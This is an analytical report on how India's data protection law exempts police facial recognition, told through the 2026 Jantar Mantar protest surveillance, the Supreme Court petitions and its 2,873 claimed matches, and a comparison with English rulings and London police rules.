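*Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), a paper by the law firm ELP, finds the section in "direct tension" with the right to privacy and argues that the government should have to give reasons. Section 17(5), which has attracted less attention, lets the Union exempt any data fiduciary from any provision of the Act for a period it chooses. The Union can use this power for the first five years after the Act commences, and Section 17(5) does not limit the reasons for doing so.

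It is unclear whether the government has drafted an exemption for any police body. None could apply before May 2027, when Section 17 takes effect. Most forces may not need one, since the crime exemption already covers their investigations. An agency that wanted to avoid the security duty, or that monitored people without looking for any breach of the law, would have more reason to seek one.

### The Data Protection Board

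The Union government appoints the Board's chairperson and members for two-year terms and can reappoint them. A committee led by the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, recommends candidates for chairperson. The committee also includes the top officials for law and information technology and two experts. The information technology secretary leads a similar committee for the other members. The Board needs the government's approval to hire staff.

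Section 28 requires the Board to act independently, and the government must hear members before removing them. But a complaint against Delhi Police, who report to the Union home ministry, would go to members whom the same government chose and who might hope for another term. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, warned against assuming that creating a regulator by law makes it independent. The arrangement resembles the committee of officials that the Supreme Court set up to review phone tapping. In a state run by an opposition party, the worry might instead be that a Union-appointed regulator could punish the state's police selectively.

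On paper, the Data Protection Board can summon state officers, question them on oath, inspect records and issue binding directions. It cannot seize equipment that a police force needs for its daily work. The largest fine, for inadequate data security, is Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), nearly a third of the reported cost of Delhi's Safe City project. The Board may impose a fine only if it finds the breach "significant".

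All fines go into the Union government's main account. A fine on Delhi Police, which the Union funds, would therefore return to the Union, while a fine on Telangana's police would move money from the state to the Union. The wrongly matched person would receive nothing in either case, and no officer would pay.

The Act also removes one existing route to compensation. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets people claim damages from companies that negligently fail to protect sensitive data. It never applied to the police, but it could apply to a supplier that leaked a police face database. The DPDP Act repeals the section from May 2027 and bars civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers. The High Courts and the Supreme Court keep their constitutional powers, under which they have sometimes awarded compensation for breaches of fundamental rights, mostly for death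 or abuse in custody.

The Data Protection Board has no chairperson or members yet. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days to apply. It had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Consent managers can already apply to the Board for registration, but it has no one to decide on their applications.

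Courts have nevertheless been sending litigants to the Board, as *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) points out. This could hurt people who challenge police systems, because a High Court often declines a petition when the petitioner has another effective remedy. Even with all five members in place, the Board would not be an effective remedy for a wrongful match, because the crime exemption leaves it only security requirements to enforce.

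### Impact assessments for police forces and suppliers

The Act's most promising provisions for overseeing AI apply only to a "significant data fiduciary", an organisation that the Union government selects because of the volume and sensitivity of its data, the risk to people's rights, or similar factors. Every year, such an organisation must assess how its processing affects those rights and carry out an audit, and whoever does this work must report the main findings to the Board. The organisation must also check that its algorithms are not likely to put those rights at risk.

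A police force with hundreds of thousands of faces on file would fit the criteria well. But these duties are in Section 10, which also does not apply to processing covered by the crime exemption. If the government designated Delhi Police, the yearly assessment might have to cover their personnel records but not their watchlist. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported an order that clarified the audit duty. Such orders must be consistent with the Act, so they could not extend audits to processing that the Act exempts.

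Whether the Act reaches a supplier depends on what the supplier does with the data:

- If it sells software that the police run on their own computers, it may process no personal data and have no duties at all.
- If it hosts the face database for the police, it is a data processor. The police remain responsible, and their contract with it must provide for security.
- If it uses police photographs to improve a product that it sells to others, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a data fiduciary itself.

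The crime exemption should not apply to the supplier in the last case, because improving a commercial product is hard to describe as investigating an offence. The company would then need either the consent of the people in the photographs or a legitimate use, and none of the uses listed in Section 7 fits well. The government could also designate it a significant data fiduciary. The supplier might argue that better software helps to catch criminals. This argument has some chance of succeeding, because the exemption requires only that the processing be "in the interest of" detection.

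The algorithm check is also limited. It covers software for hosting, displaying, storing, sharing and similar handling of data, but the rule does not mention comparing or matching, the step where facial recognition errors occur.

The police cannot cite the Act as a reason for leaving their systems untested. Section 17(2)(b) exempts research and statistics that do not lead to decisions about individuals, if the researchers follow the standards in the Rules. Measuring a false positive identification rate on stored photographs should qualify.

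### The security duty and the Tamil Nadu breach

In May 2024 hackers broke into the facial recognition portal of the police in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The police blamed a compromised administrator password and said the account had only limited access. The breach is a useful test of the one substantial duty that police forces will keep under the Act, although that duty was not in force then and still is not.

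The Rules require a data fiduciary, at a minimum, to protect data by means such as encryption or masking and to control access to its systems. It must also keep logs for a year and review them to detect intruders, maintain backups, and include security terms in its suppliers' contracts.

A stolen password would not by itself prove a breach of this duty, because the Act requires only reasonable safeguards. The Board would have to ask whether the portal required a second proof of identity, whether anyone noticed the unusual login, and whether the account gave its holder more access than they needed. The Rules prescribe none of these precautions by name, so much would depend on the Board's view of what was reasonable. The breach of Telangana's TSCOP app in the same year looks like an easier case, because passwords visible in plain text are hard to reconcile with serious access control.

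The larger weakness is that the Board might never hear of a breach. An ordinary company must tell the Board and each affected person without delay, and give the Board a detailed account within 72 hours. The crime exemption removes that duty for police investigations. The Board can open an inquiry only after a notice of the breach, a complaint from an affected person, a reference from a government or a direction from a court. If the police don't disclose a breach, the people affected will not know they have a reason to complain. In the Tamil Nadu case, the public knew of the leak, so someone could have complained. Victims of stolen face data cannot change their faces as they would a password, yet a theft the public didn't know about could go unexamined.

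The logging rule may be the most useful part of the duty. It is meant to catch intruders, but a log of who viewed the data should also show which officer ran a search and when. Once the rule takes effect, a police force would struggle to claim in court that it had no such log for the past year. A defence lawyer would need a judge's order to see the log, and would have to ask for one within a year of the search.

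### The change to the right to information

The Act has already changed one check on the police, the Right to Information Act 2005. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had nothing to do with any public activity or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, but they had to release it if a larger public interest justified doing so. Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act replaced these rules with a single exemption for "information which relates to personal information". Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025) reported that the change came into effect in November 2025 and that critics saw it as a serious threat to transparency.

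Awkwardly for the government, officials gained the wider power to withhold information 18 months before anyone could use the Act to protect their own data.

The government argues that privacy has been a fundamental right since the Puttaswamy ruling and that the old clause did not protect it properly. It adds that nothing important is lost, because Section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still lets a public body release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Critics reply that Section 8(2) uses the word "may", so release is optional. Before the change, an official had to show that disclosure would invade someone's privacy. Now the official need only show that the information is personal, and the applicant must justify its release. The change makes refusal much easier, though it is not a complete ban.

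The effect on police AI is probably modest. Error rates, match thresholds and contract prices are not personal information, and Delhi Police relied on the exemption for trade secrets when they refused to disclose their system's accuracy. The new clause matters more for questions about individuals, such as who approved a purchase, which officers ran the most searches, or what happened to an officer who looked up a neighbour. Officials could even use it to refuse to tell people whether their own photograph is on a watchlist. The phrase "relates to" is also easy to apply too broadly, since on a very literal reading the number of faces in a database relates to personal information.

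### The Supreme Court challenges

Several petitions against the Act are before the Supreme Court. At a hearing in August 2026 on the change to the Right to Information Act, the judges said they would have to strike a careful balance between that right and privacy, according to Roy, in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*

A second group of challengers, the Digital News Publishers Association with 21 publishers including NDTV and Network18, joined in October. They objected that the Act has no exemption for journalism, The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026) reported. Their lawyer told the court that this amounted to censorship before publication, according to *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026). On 27 October the court asked the government to respond,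 including to a request to suspend the disputed provisions. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the court listed the case for 17 November with the earlier ones. There appears to be no report of what happened that day, or of any ruling by December 2026.

The publishers' case matters to police oversight because journalists have done some of the best checking of police systems. When the Indian Express compared people flagged by Delhi's system with prison records, it processed the personal data of people accused of serious crimes, who were unlikely to consent. From May 2027, a newspaper that did the same would need a ground for processing that data, and Section 7 does not list journalism. Its reporters could be fined up to Rs 50 crore, although the police who compiled the list of flagged people would be exempt.

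According to news reports, the arguments in these cases focus on transparency and the press, so the petitioners could win on both without changing the police exemptions.

### Whether the exemptions are proportionate

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who introduced the bill, defended the exemptions in Parliament in 2023 by asking whether police hunting an offender should first obtain the offender's consent. He was right that they should not have to. A right to see police files would also let a gang find out which of its members the police were watching, and a right to erasure would let a burglar have his record deleted. The government can also argue that the exemption gives the police no new powers and that they must still follow criminal procedure law.

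The government can also point to the 6,915 consultation responses that, according to its press office, PIB, helped to shape the Rules. But the police exemptions are in the Act itself, which the Rules cannot alter.

Under the proportionality test, the crime exemption would satisfy legality and legitimate aim, since Parliament enacted it to fight crime. It should also pass suitability. Necessity is harder to show, because the exemption removes duties that the police could carry out without alerting a suspect, such as keeping watchlist entries accurate, reporting leaks to the Board and measuring how often the software is wrong. The government could have chosen a narrower exemption that lifted a duty only where, and for as long as, complying would prejudice an investigation.

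The Rules require state bodies that hand out benefits to use only the data they need, make "reasonable efforts" to keep them accurate, and retain them no longer than the purpose requires. Nothing comparable applies to a police watchlist. The police might object that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an anonymous tip or a blurred still, but a "reasonable efforts" standard does not require a guarantee. Because the government has written such standards for food rations, it would struggle to persuade a court that none could work for face searches. The European Union also keeps police work out of its general data protection regulation, but covers it with a separate directive.

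The government can reply that the cameras invade privacy, not the exemption from the statute, and that a court can review the cameras directly. This is partly right, and striking down the exemption would not switch off any system. But if the Act's duties do not apply to a face search, a police force cannot cite the Act as the fair procedure that Article 21 requires. The Act was welcomed as long overdue, as *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) recalled, but it supplies few of the missing safeguards for police cameras.

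The power to exempt whole agencies is more vulnerable. It requires no finding of necessity, no time limit and no outside review. A court might save it by reading in conditions like those from Anuradha Bhasin's case about internet shutdowns, which would require the government to publish its reasons and consider less drastic measures. Removing the security duty should still fail the necessity stage, even under the "equally effective" wording, because it is hard to think of an investigation that would suffer if the police had to protect their own database.

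## Facial recognition at the 2026 Jantar Mantar protests

Delhi Police used facial recognition on protesters at Jantar Mantar in July 2026. Most duties in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act do not start until May 2027, so the protesters have had to rely on the Constitution. Their challenge to facial recognition in crowds is before the Supreme Court, which had not ruled on it by December 2026.

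The protests at Jantar Mantar, a site in central Delhi where the authorities allow demonstrations, followed a leak of questions from NEET, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led them with several student and youth organisations. Bar and Bench's *Acted with maximum restraint, over 240 cops injured in Jantar Mantar protests* dates the first protests to 6 June. Rahim dates the police-permitted sit-in and hunger strike to around 20 June.

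On 20 July the protesters tried to march to Parliament. The police put the crowd at more than 30,000 (Jain, 2026, *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*). They say the crowd broke through several layers of barricades and that over 240 officers were hurt. Protesters accuse the police of excessive force, which the police deny.

### What the police used

The police announced part of the deployment. The Week (2026) reported that, after the clashes, police placed four facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points to look in real time for wanted people and habitual offenders already in police records. Most of the other claims come from Rahim's petition, which relies largely on news reports.

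| Measure | Rahim's account | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Four facial recognition units | Linked to the Delhi Police database | The police announced them |
| Ikshana, a van with cameras | Matched faces in live video | Photographs of a van at the site |
| AjnaLens smart glasses | Matched the faces of people officers looked at | Purchase records, and photographs of smart glasses |
| Abhigyan fingerprint app | Checked protesters' prints at random, without arresting them | None reported |

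The photographs are good evidence that the equipment was at the protest, but they cannot show whether the face-matching software was running. LiveLaw's *When State Watches Protest* described a command vehicle with 360-degree cameras on a telescopic mast, and personnel wearing AI-enabled glasses. The purchase records prove that the police bought AjnaLens glasses, but not what officers did with them at the protest. The News Minute reported Meta smart glasses instead, so the make is uncertain, and officers may have worn both kinds.

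Rahim also alleges that officers, some in plain clothes, filmed people from close range with drones, body cameras and their own phones. If officers used their own phones, the police may have no central record of that footage and no way to delete it.

It is unclear when the face matching began. Rahim alleges surveillance from the first day of the sit-in, the police figures start on 20 July, and The Week reports that the four units arrived after that day's clashes. The police may have had other cameras running on 20 July, or may have searched recordings of the march afterwards. The second possibility matters because the petition mainly challenges live scanning, and an order against live use alone would still let the police film a crowd and search the footage later.

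### The cases in order

Two challenges followed within days. Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader at Jawaharlal Nehru University, petitioned the Delhi High Court after protesters complained of continuous filming and intimidation. The Union government replied that it was ironic to claim privacy at a protest. On 28 July, Rahim, who sits in Parliament's upper house for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), filed his petition in the Supreme Court.

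The Supreme Court was already hearing complaints about how the police had treated the protesters. At a hearing on 3 August, a lawyer objected that the government had identified people by facial recognition without their consent. Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, replied that the police had also used social media and "other things", according to live notes by LiveLaw (2026).

On 13 August Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana agreed to hear Rahim's petition with the earlier ones. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported that Rahim's lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, told the judges private companies were hosting data the police had taken without permission.

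The police responded on 18 August with an affidavit defending the system as a legitimate and proportionate way to keep public order, prevent crime and protect life and property, Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests only to find those with*. In court, Mehta said the system captured only "hardened criminals", and Guruswamy replied that the police "collect all pictures" (LiveLaw, 2026).

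That day, the judges said they would set up a high-powered committee on alleged police excesses. The chief justice suggested that a committee could give an opinion and the court could then examine the matter. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* treats the committee and the facial recognition case as separate, so the committee may never examine the cameras.

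According to Civilsdaily, the Supreme Court also quashed every first information report arising from the student protests, but the same order let the government proceed against people the software had identified. If that summary is accurate, the order gives a match much more weight than the police say they give it. If two students stood side by side on 20 July, only the one whose face matched a police record would still be at risk of a case. The order may well require the police to verify a match first, but a wrongly matched person would still start in a worse position than everyone else in the crowd.

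On 3 November the court issued notice on another petition about facial surveillance at designated protest sites. It appears to concern protests against the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. According to Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*, Justice Bagchi asked what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy in a public place. There appears to be no later order in any of these cases.

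### What the 2,873 matches consist of

The police told the court that between 20 and 26 July their system had matched 2,873 people at the site with existing records. Crime Kundli, a police database of criminal records, produced 2,402 of the matches, and dossiers produced the other 471. The police linked 92 people to more than ten cases each and classed 47 as history-sheeters, Brut reported.

Those figures do not fit Mehta's description of "hardened criminals". The 92 people with more than ten cases are 3% of the total, and the 47 history-sheeters are less than 2%. The police say that the records concern serious offences such as murder, robbery, rape and crimes under the arms and drugs laws, and exclude petty matters such as traffic fines. However, a record may show only that the police once accused someone. The police have not said how many of the 2,873 people had been convicted, how many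 had been acquitted, or how many were wanted in July. The figure also does not show that any of them broke the law at the protest.

The police have also not said how many faces the system scanned. The largest reported size for Delhi's watchlist is 350,000 people, which is under 2% of a city of about 20 million. If protesters were as likely as other residents to be on it, a crowd of 30,000, the police estimate for 20 July, would include about 525 listed people. At that rate, the cameras would have had to scan about 164,000 different people in the week to identify 2,873 correctly.

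The gap has possible innocent explanations. Young men are more likely than most people to have police records, and they probably made up much of the crowd. The cameras at the entrances also scanned passers-by, and the crowd changed from day to day. But the system may have matched many people wrongly or counted some people twice. If it scanned 100,000 different people and falsely matched 0.1% of them, about 100 of the 2,873 matches would be wrong. If it falsely matched 1%, about 1,000 would be wrong.

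The number of matches that officers verified is also missing. According to the affidavit, officers act on a match only after checking in the field that the person was correctly identified and was at the protest. The total does not seem to reflect this check. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported 2,873 on 28 July, two days after the counting period ended, and the police gave the court the same number three weeks later. Either officers had confirmed every match within two days, or the police gave the judges the software's raw output and described it as people "identified".

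The Indian Express found that at least 25 of the 205 matched people were in jail at the time, which makes the second explanation far more likely. *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, notes that police and court records also confirmed the finding. An officer could have found these errors by checking the police's own files.

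There were probably more than 25 errors, because the check could catch only false matches with prisoners. If half of the listed people accused of such serious crimes are in jail at any time, and a false match is equally likely to fall on any of them, 25 exposed errors imply about 50 in the sample of 205. If only a quarter are in jail, they imply about 100. Some of the errors may come from bad records instead of bad matching, such as a photograph in the wrong person's file, but the result for that person is the same.

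The police could settle most of this with a table in their next affidavit showing the daily numbers of faces scanned, alerts raised, matches checked by officers, and matches found to be wrong.

### Whether the system captures only people with records

The police told the court that their system "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present" and made an exception for people with a criminal record. But the software has to compare a person's face before it can identify whether they have a record. A first-time protester therefore goes through the same search as a fugitive until the system reports whether there is a match.

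Mehta's claim about "profiles" may be true if a profile means a stored file with a name and a history, but it is false if it means that the system processes only the faces of listed people. Guruswamy's reply that the police "collect all pictures" describes the first stage more accurately, and Mehta's claim can be right only about the alerts.

Mehta's two statements in August can be reconciled in the same way. On 3 August he did not deny that facial recognition had helped identify protesters, and on 18 August he said it captured only serious offenders. Both could be true if the protesters it identified all had records and the police found the others through social media. Live notes of a hearing are too brief to establish whether this is what happened.

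How the system handles unmatched faces matters more for most of the crowd. The intrusion is much smaller if it deletes their templates within a second than if it keeps them. The police said they do not maintain profiles of peaceful protesters, but they have not described any deletion. Rahim cites a news report in which a senior officer said the police were following no retention guidelines at the protests and that footage might stay on their systems indefinitely.

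Deleting templates achieves little if the police keep the video. They can make new templates from it in a few minutes with better software and compare them with a longer watchlist. A student who matched nobody in July 2026 could match in 2028 if the police had since photographed her for some other reason, and the search would place her at the protest. A promise that covers only profiles would not prevent this.

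People can also acquire a record by protesting. In 2019 a Delhi Police spokesperson said the force had added "law and order suspects" to its face datasets after identifying them through old video and "behaviour analysis", according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*. It is not known whether Crime Kundli or the dossiers contain any of those people. If they do, some of the 2,873 were on the watchlist because they had attended an earlier demonstration.

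### Privacy in a public place

Justice Bagchi's question has to be answered before the proportionality test is applied. If people at a protest have no reasonable expectation of privacy, scanning their faces does not limit their right to privacy, and the police do not have to show that the scanning is authorised by law, necessary or otherwise justified under Article 21.

The Union's remark about irony is an argument for that result. People demonstrate to attract attention. They hold up placards, give interviews and expect newspapers to print their pictures. A constable may stand at the gate and recognise a man he once arrested, and nobody would call that an invasion of privacy.

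A nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court had partly answered this in 2017, when it held that people keep their privacy in public places. Justice Chelameswar, one of the judges, added that privacy depends on context. According to Basu and Sonkar, he thought that people who whisper to each other in public are claiming privacy, while someone who speaks through a loudspeaker is not.

Police lawyers will probably quote the remark about loudspeakers, since protesters often use them. But a loudspeaker makes the message public, not the name and police record of everyone listening. Most people in a crowd of 30,000 are strangers to those around them and can reasonably expect to leave without being identified. A camera that compares each face with hundreds of thousands of records, and can log the time and place, threatens that anonymity in a way that a constable at the gate doesn't, because he knows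 only a few dozen faces and will forget most of what he sees. The most sensible answer to Justice Bagchi is that protesters can expect others to see and film them, but not to identify them with facial recognition.

The one strong point in the opposing view is that a wanted man gains no right to hide by joining a crowd. This is a good reason to let the police look for him under a proper law, but it does not mean that the other 29,999 people have no interest at stake.

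Former chief justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who wrote the lead opinion on privacy, returned to the problem at a debate in Delhi on 22 November. He said that a camera that finds a lost child at a temple can also find a wanted man at a protest, and asked what makes one use constitutional and the other not: "Is it the place, the purpose, or the person?" Rajiv Shakdher, a former High Court chief justice, answered that both uses need a valid law, however good the purpose (Saluja and Thyagarajan, 2026, *When does surveillance violate privacy?*).

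Shakdher's answer deals with legality, but the two searches also differ at the later stages of proportionality review. A search for a lost child is made at a parent's request with only that child on the watchlist, while the protest search used an enormous list that nobody outside the police had seen. Location also matters because a record of who attended a protest is in effect a record of political opinion. A temple camera can also reveal religion, so a lawful search for a child would still need a rule requiring the police to delete everyone else's facial data.

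### Deterring people from protesting

Rahim argues that the surveillance interfered with privacy and also with the freedoms of speech and peaceful assembly, which Article 19 of the Constitution protects. He reasons that a measure harms a right when it deters people from using it, citing *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against offensive online messages.

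This argument could succeed even if the judges find no expectation of privacy at a protest. Article 19 lets the state impose reasonable restrictions on assembly for reasons such as public order, but only by law. The petitioners would first have to persuade the court that scanning a crowd restricts assembly, since no one was turned away from the site because of the cameras.

In a July statement, the police called the technology "a strong deterrent" that let officers watch people who might misuse the protest. The police meant that it would deter troublemakers, but the cameras may also deter a student walking past, because she cannot see the watchlist and may not know whether an old complaint against her is on it.

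Rahim calls the deterrent effect "actual and manifest", a stronger claim than his evidence supports. He describes officers pushing cameras into protesters' faces, photographing women in rain-soaked clothes, and threatening to send pictures to protesters' parents and colleges. If true, these are serious abuses, and the threats would especially frighten students who depend on their parents and colleges. But the officers could do all of this with ordinary cameras, so a ban on facial recognition would not stop it. He gives no figures on people who stayed away because of face matching, and tens of thousands came on 20 July. His case would be stronger with statements from students who decided not to return after the police announced the four units.

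### What the suppliers can see

Rahim named as respondents Aditya Infotech, which supplied the Ikshana van under its CP PLUS brand, and Dimension NXG, which supplied the AjnaLens glasses. He says that CP PLUS software is built into the live monitoring and that the police have disclosed no agreement on how Aditya Infotech must handle the data. He argues that this creates a "real risk" that the company has access to protesters' faces.

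Guruswamy went further in court, saying that the companies host the data, but the petition does not establish this. A company could sell the police a van fitted with cameras and never see the footage. It could also store the video on its own servers, or see footage while repairing the software remotely. The contracts would show which arrangement the police chose, but the police have not published them.

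The petition has an unusual advantage because both companies have to answer it. Right to Information (RTI) requests go to public bodies, and Delhi Police have refused them, citing trade secrets. A judge can order a private company to state in an affidavit where it keeps the data and who can access it. Because false statements in an affidavit can lead to prosecution, it would probably be more reliable than a police assurance about servers the police do not run.

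### The proportionality test, step by step

The petitioners have the advantage on legality. Rahim attached the police's standing orders on protests and found nothing in them about biometric data. He omits a separate police order of June 2022 that authorises facial recognition for suspects and known criminals, but he also argues that no executive order can meet the legality requirement. At the November debate, Chandrachud asked whether a standing order that lets police film crowds could authorise them to identify individuals. Balbir Singh, a senior advocate defending the state's surveillance powers, accepted that executive instructions might not be enough. His concession binds nobody because he was not speaking for the police, but it suggests that relying on executive orders is hard to defend.

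The police told the court that they hold the biometric data of listed people under statute. This is largely right for photographs taken under the 2022 identification law, but the dispute is mainly about the faces of people who are not listed.

The police should easily be able to show a legitimate aim. A crowd had broken through barricades and officers had been hurt, and preventing a repeat is an ordinary police duty. If some officers threatened to send photographs to students' parents, those threats had no legitimate aim, but they would not make the aim of the whole system improper.

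The number of matches does not by itself establish suitability. The cameras were supposed to keep the peace, and the police have reported no case in which a match prevented violence or led officers to someone carrying a weapon. They could reply that deterrence leaves no record, and that officers can watch the 47 history-sheeters if they know where they are. Courts require little more than a rational connection at this stage, so this reply would probably be enough. The argument is weaker for the other 2,826 people, since someone with one old case against them has the same right to attend a protest as anyone else.

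The police also said that protesters without criminal backgrounds would not face investigation, Madhyamam reported. This implies that two people who did the same thing on 20 July may be treated differently because one has a prior record, which raises an equality question under Article 14. When there is evidence of an offence, a record can be a reason to check someone first, but it is not evidence that the person committed the offence.

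On necessity, Rahim lists the milder measures that the police already had, including barricades, checks at the entrances, riot police and ordinary video. The police have an obvious answer, because by their account the crowd broke through the barricades. But knowing the names of people in a crowd does not hold a barricade. The better alternatives for a court to consider are narrower versions of the same search:

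- The police could run face searches only on footage that shows someone committing an offence. Peaceful protesters would then stay out of the search, although it could not prevent violence in advance.
- They could scan live but limit the watchlist to people with outstanding warrants or a recorded history of violence at protests. A list of 3,500 names would produce about a hundredth of the false matches that a list of 350,000 does. Everyone would still pass through the software.

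Neither alternative would find as many people as the July system did, so a judge who requires an "equally effective" alternative could reject both. A judge who asks whether they would substantially serve public order would have trouble explaining why the police needed the full list.

At the balancing stage, the police can argue that an unmatched protester loses almost nothing, because the scan takes a fraction of a second and nobody acts on it. This is their best argument, but it holds only if the footage is deleted. If the footage is kept for years, the harm is a lasting record of the person's attendance at a protest against the government. The police have the evidence on both sides, including the retention settings and the number of useful arrests, but have shown the court little of it. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the state should therefore find against them for now.

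Field verification is the only procedural safeguard the police have described in any detail, and the fact that the matches included prisoners is poor evidence that it works. According to Rahim, the police apply the 80% threshold without explaining it, have published no limit on retention, and put up no signs at the site.

His argument about signs relies on *Paramvir Singh Saini v. Baljit Singh*, in which the Supreme Court required police stations to display notices about their CCTV cameras. That ruling was meant to protect people in custody from the police, so it is not a close precedent for street cameras. The police's own statement is a better argument for notice, because a deterrent works only on people who know about it. The police can hardly claim that a sign would have defeated the purpose.

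### What the petition asks the court to order

Rahim mainly asks the court to order the police to stop using facial recognition and similar surveillance on people at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it. He also asks the court to declare the July surveillance unconstitutional. The order would not cover the cameras at railway stations, markets and trade fairs, which makes it easier for the judges to grant but would leave most of Delhi's system running without a statute.

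As a fallback, he asks for a data protection impact assessment before every deployment of facial recognition. Such an assessment sets out what data a system will use, whom it could harm and how to reduce that harm. Unlike the main request, this one would also cover deployments outside protests.

The fallback is weak as he words it because it does not require anyone outside the police to write or approve the assessment, or require the police to publish it. A force could complete a form and scan a crowd the same day. It is also unclear what "deployment" means for fixed cameras that run all year. The court could strengthen the fallback by requiring the police to publish each assessment with the watchlist's size and source, the match threshold, the retention period, and error rates measured on Delhi's own cameras.

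Press reports disagree with the petition about whether the police had made such an assessment before. Both articles in The Pioneer reported that the petition cited an RTI reply confirming that there had been none. The petition's grounds claim only that there is "nothing to suggest" that the police carried one out, and demand that they prove they did. The confusion probably comes from the 2022 RTI replies that Rahim attached, in which the police admitted that they had not analysed the technology's effect on privacy. Those replies cannot prove what the police did in July 2026. The police could easily rebut the claim by producing an assessment, but they do not appear to have done so.

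Other requests concern what the police and the companies must reveal:

- the equipment they used and the databases they searched;
- the match threshold, and what officers did after a match;
- the contracts with suppliers, and where any data are now;
- the legal basis for checking protesters' fingerprints.

The judges could order this disclosure soon, without deciding the constitutional question, and it would give them most of the facts they need to decide that question.

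The deletion requests are harder to carry out. Rahim wants the police to stop using the protest data except for specific serious offences, and the NCRB and the companies to delete what they hold. He also wants anyone who was at the site to be able to find out whether the police hold an image of their face or a match score, ask for its removal, and appeal to an independent authority. To answer a person's request, the police would have to search hours of video for their face, probably with the same software. Deleting all the footage of people who are not under investigation would avoid these searches.

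Wholesale deletion could destroy evidence of police violence. Protesters who say officers beat them may need the same recordings to prove it to the committee. Rahim allows for this by letting the court preserve limited data for the present case. Under a simpler order, the court registry would hold a sealed copy of the video, and the police would delete every template and match result they do not need for a named investigation.

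He also asks the court to bar the police from building a watchlist from the protest, and to bar the suppliers from using protesters' faces to train or test their products. Both orders would be easy to follow. The police have already told the court that they keep no profiles of peaceful protesters, so an order against listing those protesters would only require what the police say they already do.

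## English court rulings and Indian proposals for regulating police facial recognition

Indian courts have not yet decided whether police may scan faces in public, and the police have published no policy that petitioners could challenge. English courts have ruled on live facial recognition twice, and both times they had written police rules to examine. South Wales Police lost in 2020 because their rules left too much to individual officers' discretion. London's Metropolitan Police won in April 2026 with a policy that sets out who officers may look for and where.

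### Why South Wales Police lost

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near police cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and again in March 2018. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times in two years, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges was not on a watchlist, so the software would have deleted his facial data almost immediately.

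He could still bring a claim. The court that first heard the case held that police do not interfere with people's private lives merely by photographing them in public, but that turning a face into biometric data does interfere, even if police discard the data at once. Justice Bagchi could use this distinction to answer his question about privacy at the Delhi protests.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the police on three grounds. The first was legality. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", and the force had no clear guidance on who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could operate. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could fit almost anyone. Second, the force had written its data protection impact assessment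 on the mistaken assumption that the cameras did not infringe privacy. Third, although the judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to check.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor, and they did not give that effect more weight just because the cameras had also scanned thousands of other people. Delhi Police will probably quote this reasoning at the balancing stage. But the reasoning assumes that the software deletes unmatched faces at once, a feature the judges called "crucial", and Delhi Police have not described any deletion.

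### The Metropolitan Police's new rules

In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, after facial recognition software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The officers doubted the match but threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints. That May, he and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the force. The force issued a new policy in September and later paid Thompson a settlement. It had decided to review its rules two months before the claim, though the lawsuit may well have influenced the new policy. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* presents the policy as a result of the lawsuit.

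| | South Wales Police, 2017–2019 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 | Delhi Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may go on the watchlist | Suspects and wanted people, but also anyone "where intelligence is required" | Defined groups, such as people wanted by a court or suspected of a serious crime | "Suspected individuals or known criminals" |
| Where cameras may operate | No criteria | Hotspots, key infrastructure, events under threat, or places where intelligence suggests a listed person will be | No published criteria |
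| Unmatched faces | Deleted almost at once | Template deleted at once, face blurred on officers' screens | No published rule |

The London policy also requires officers to delete each watchlist within 24 hours and nearly all video within 31 days. An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply in writing and supply assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. A second officer must refuse unless the cameras are likely to achieve the aim, no less intrusive method would do, and the gain justifies the interference. These conditions closely follow the Indian proportionality test, but the police have to apply them before they scan anyone.

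The force publishes the policy and the impact assessments, normally announces each use in advance, and puts up signs outside the area where the cameras can recognise a face. An alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest.

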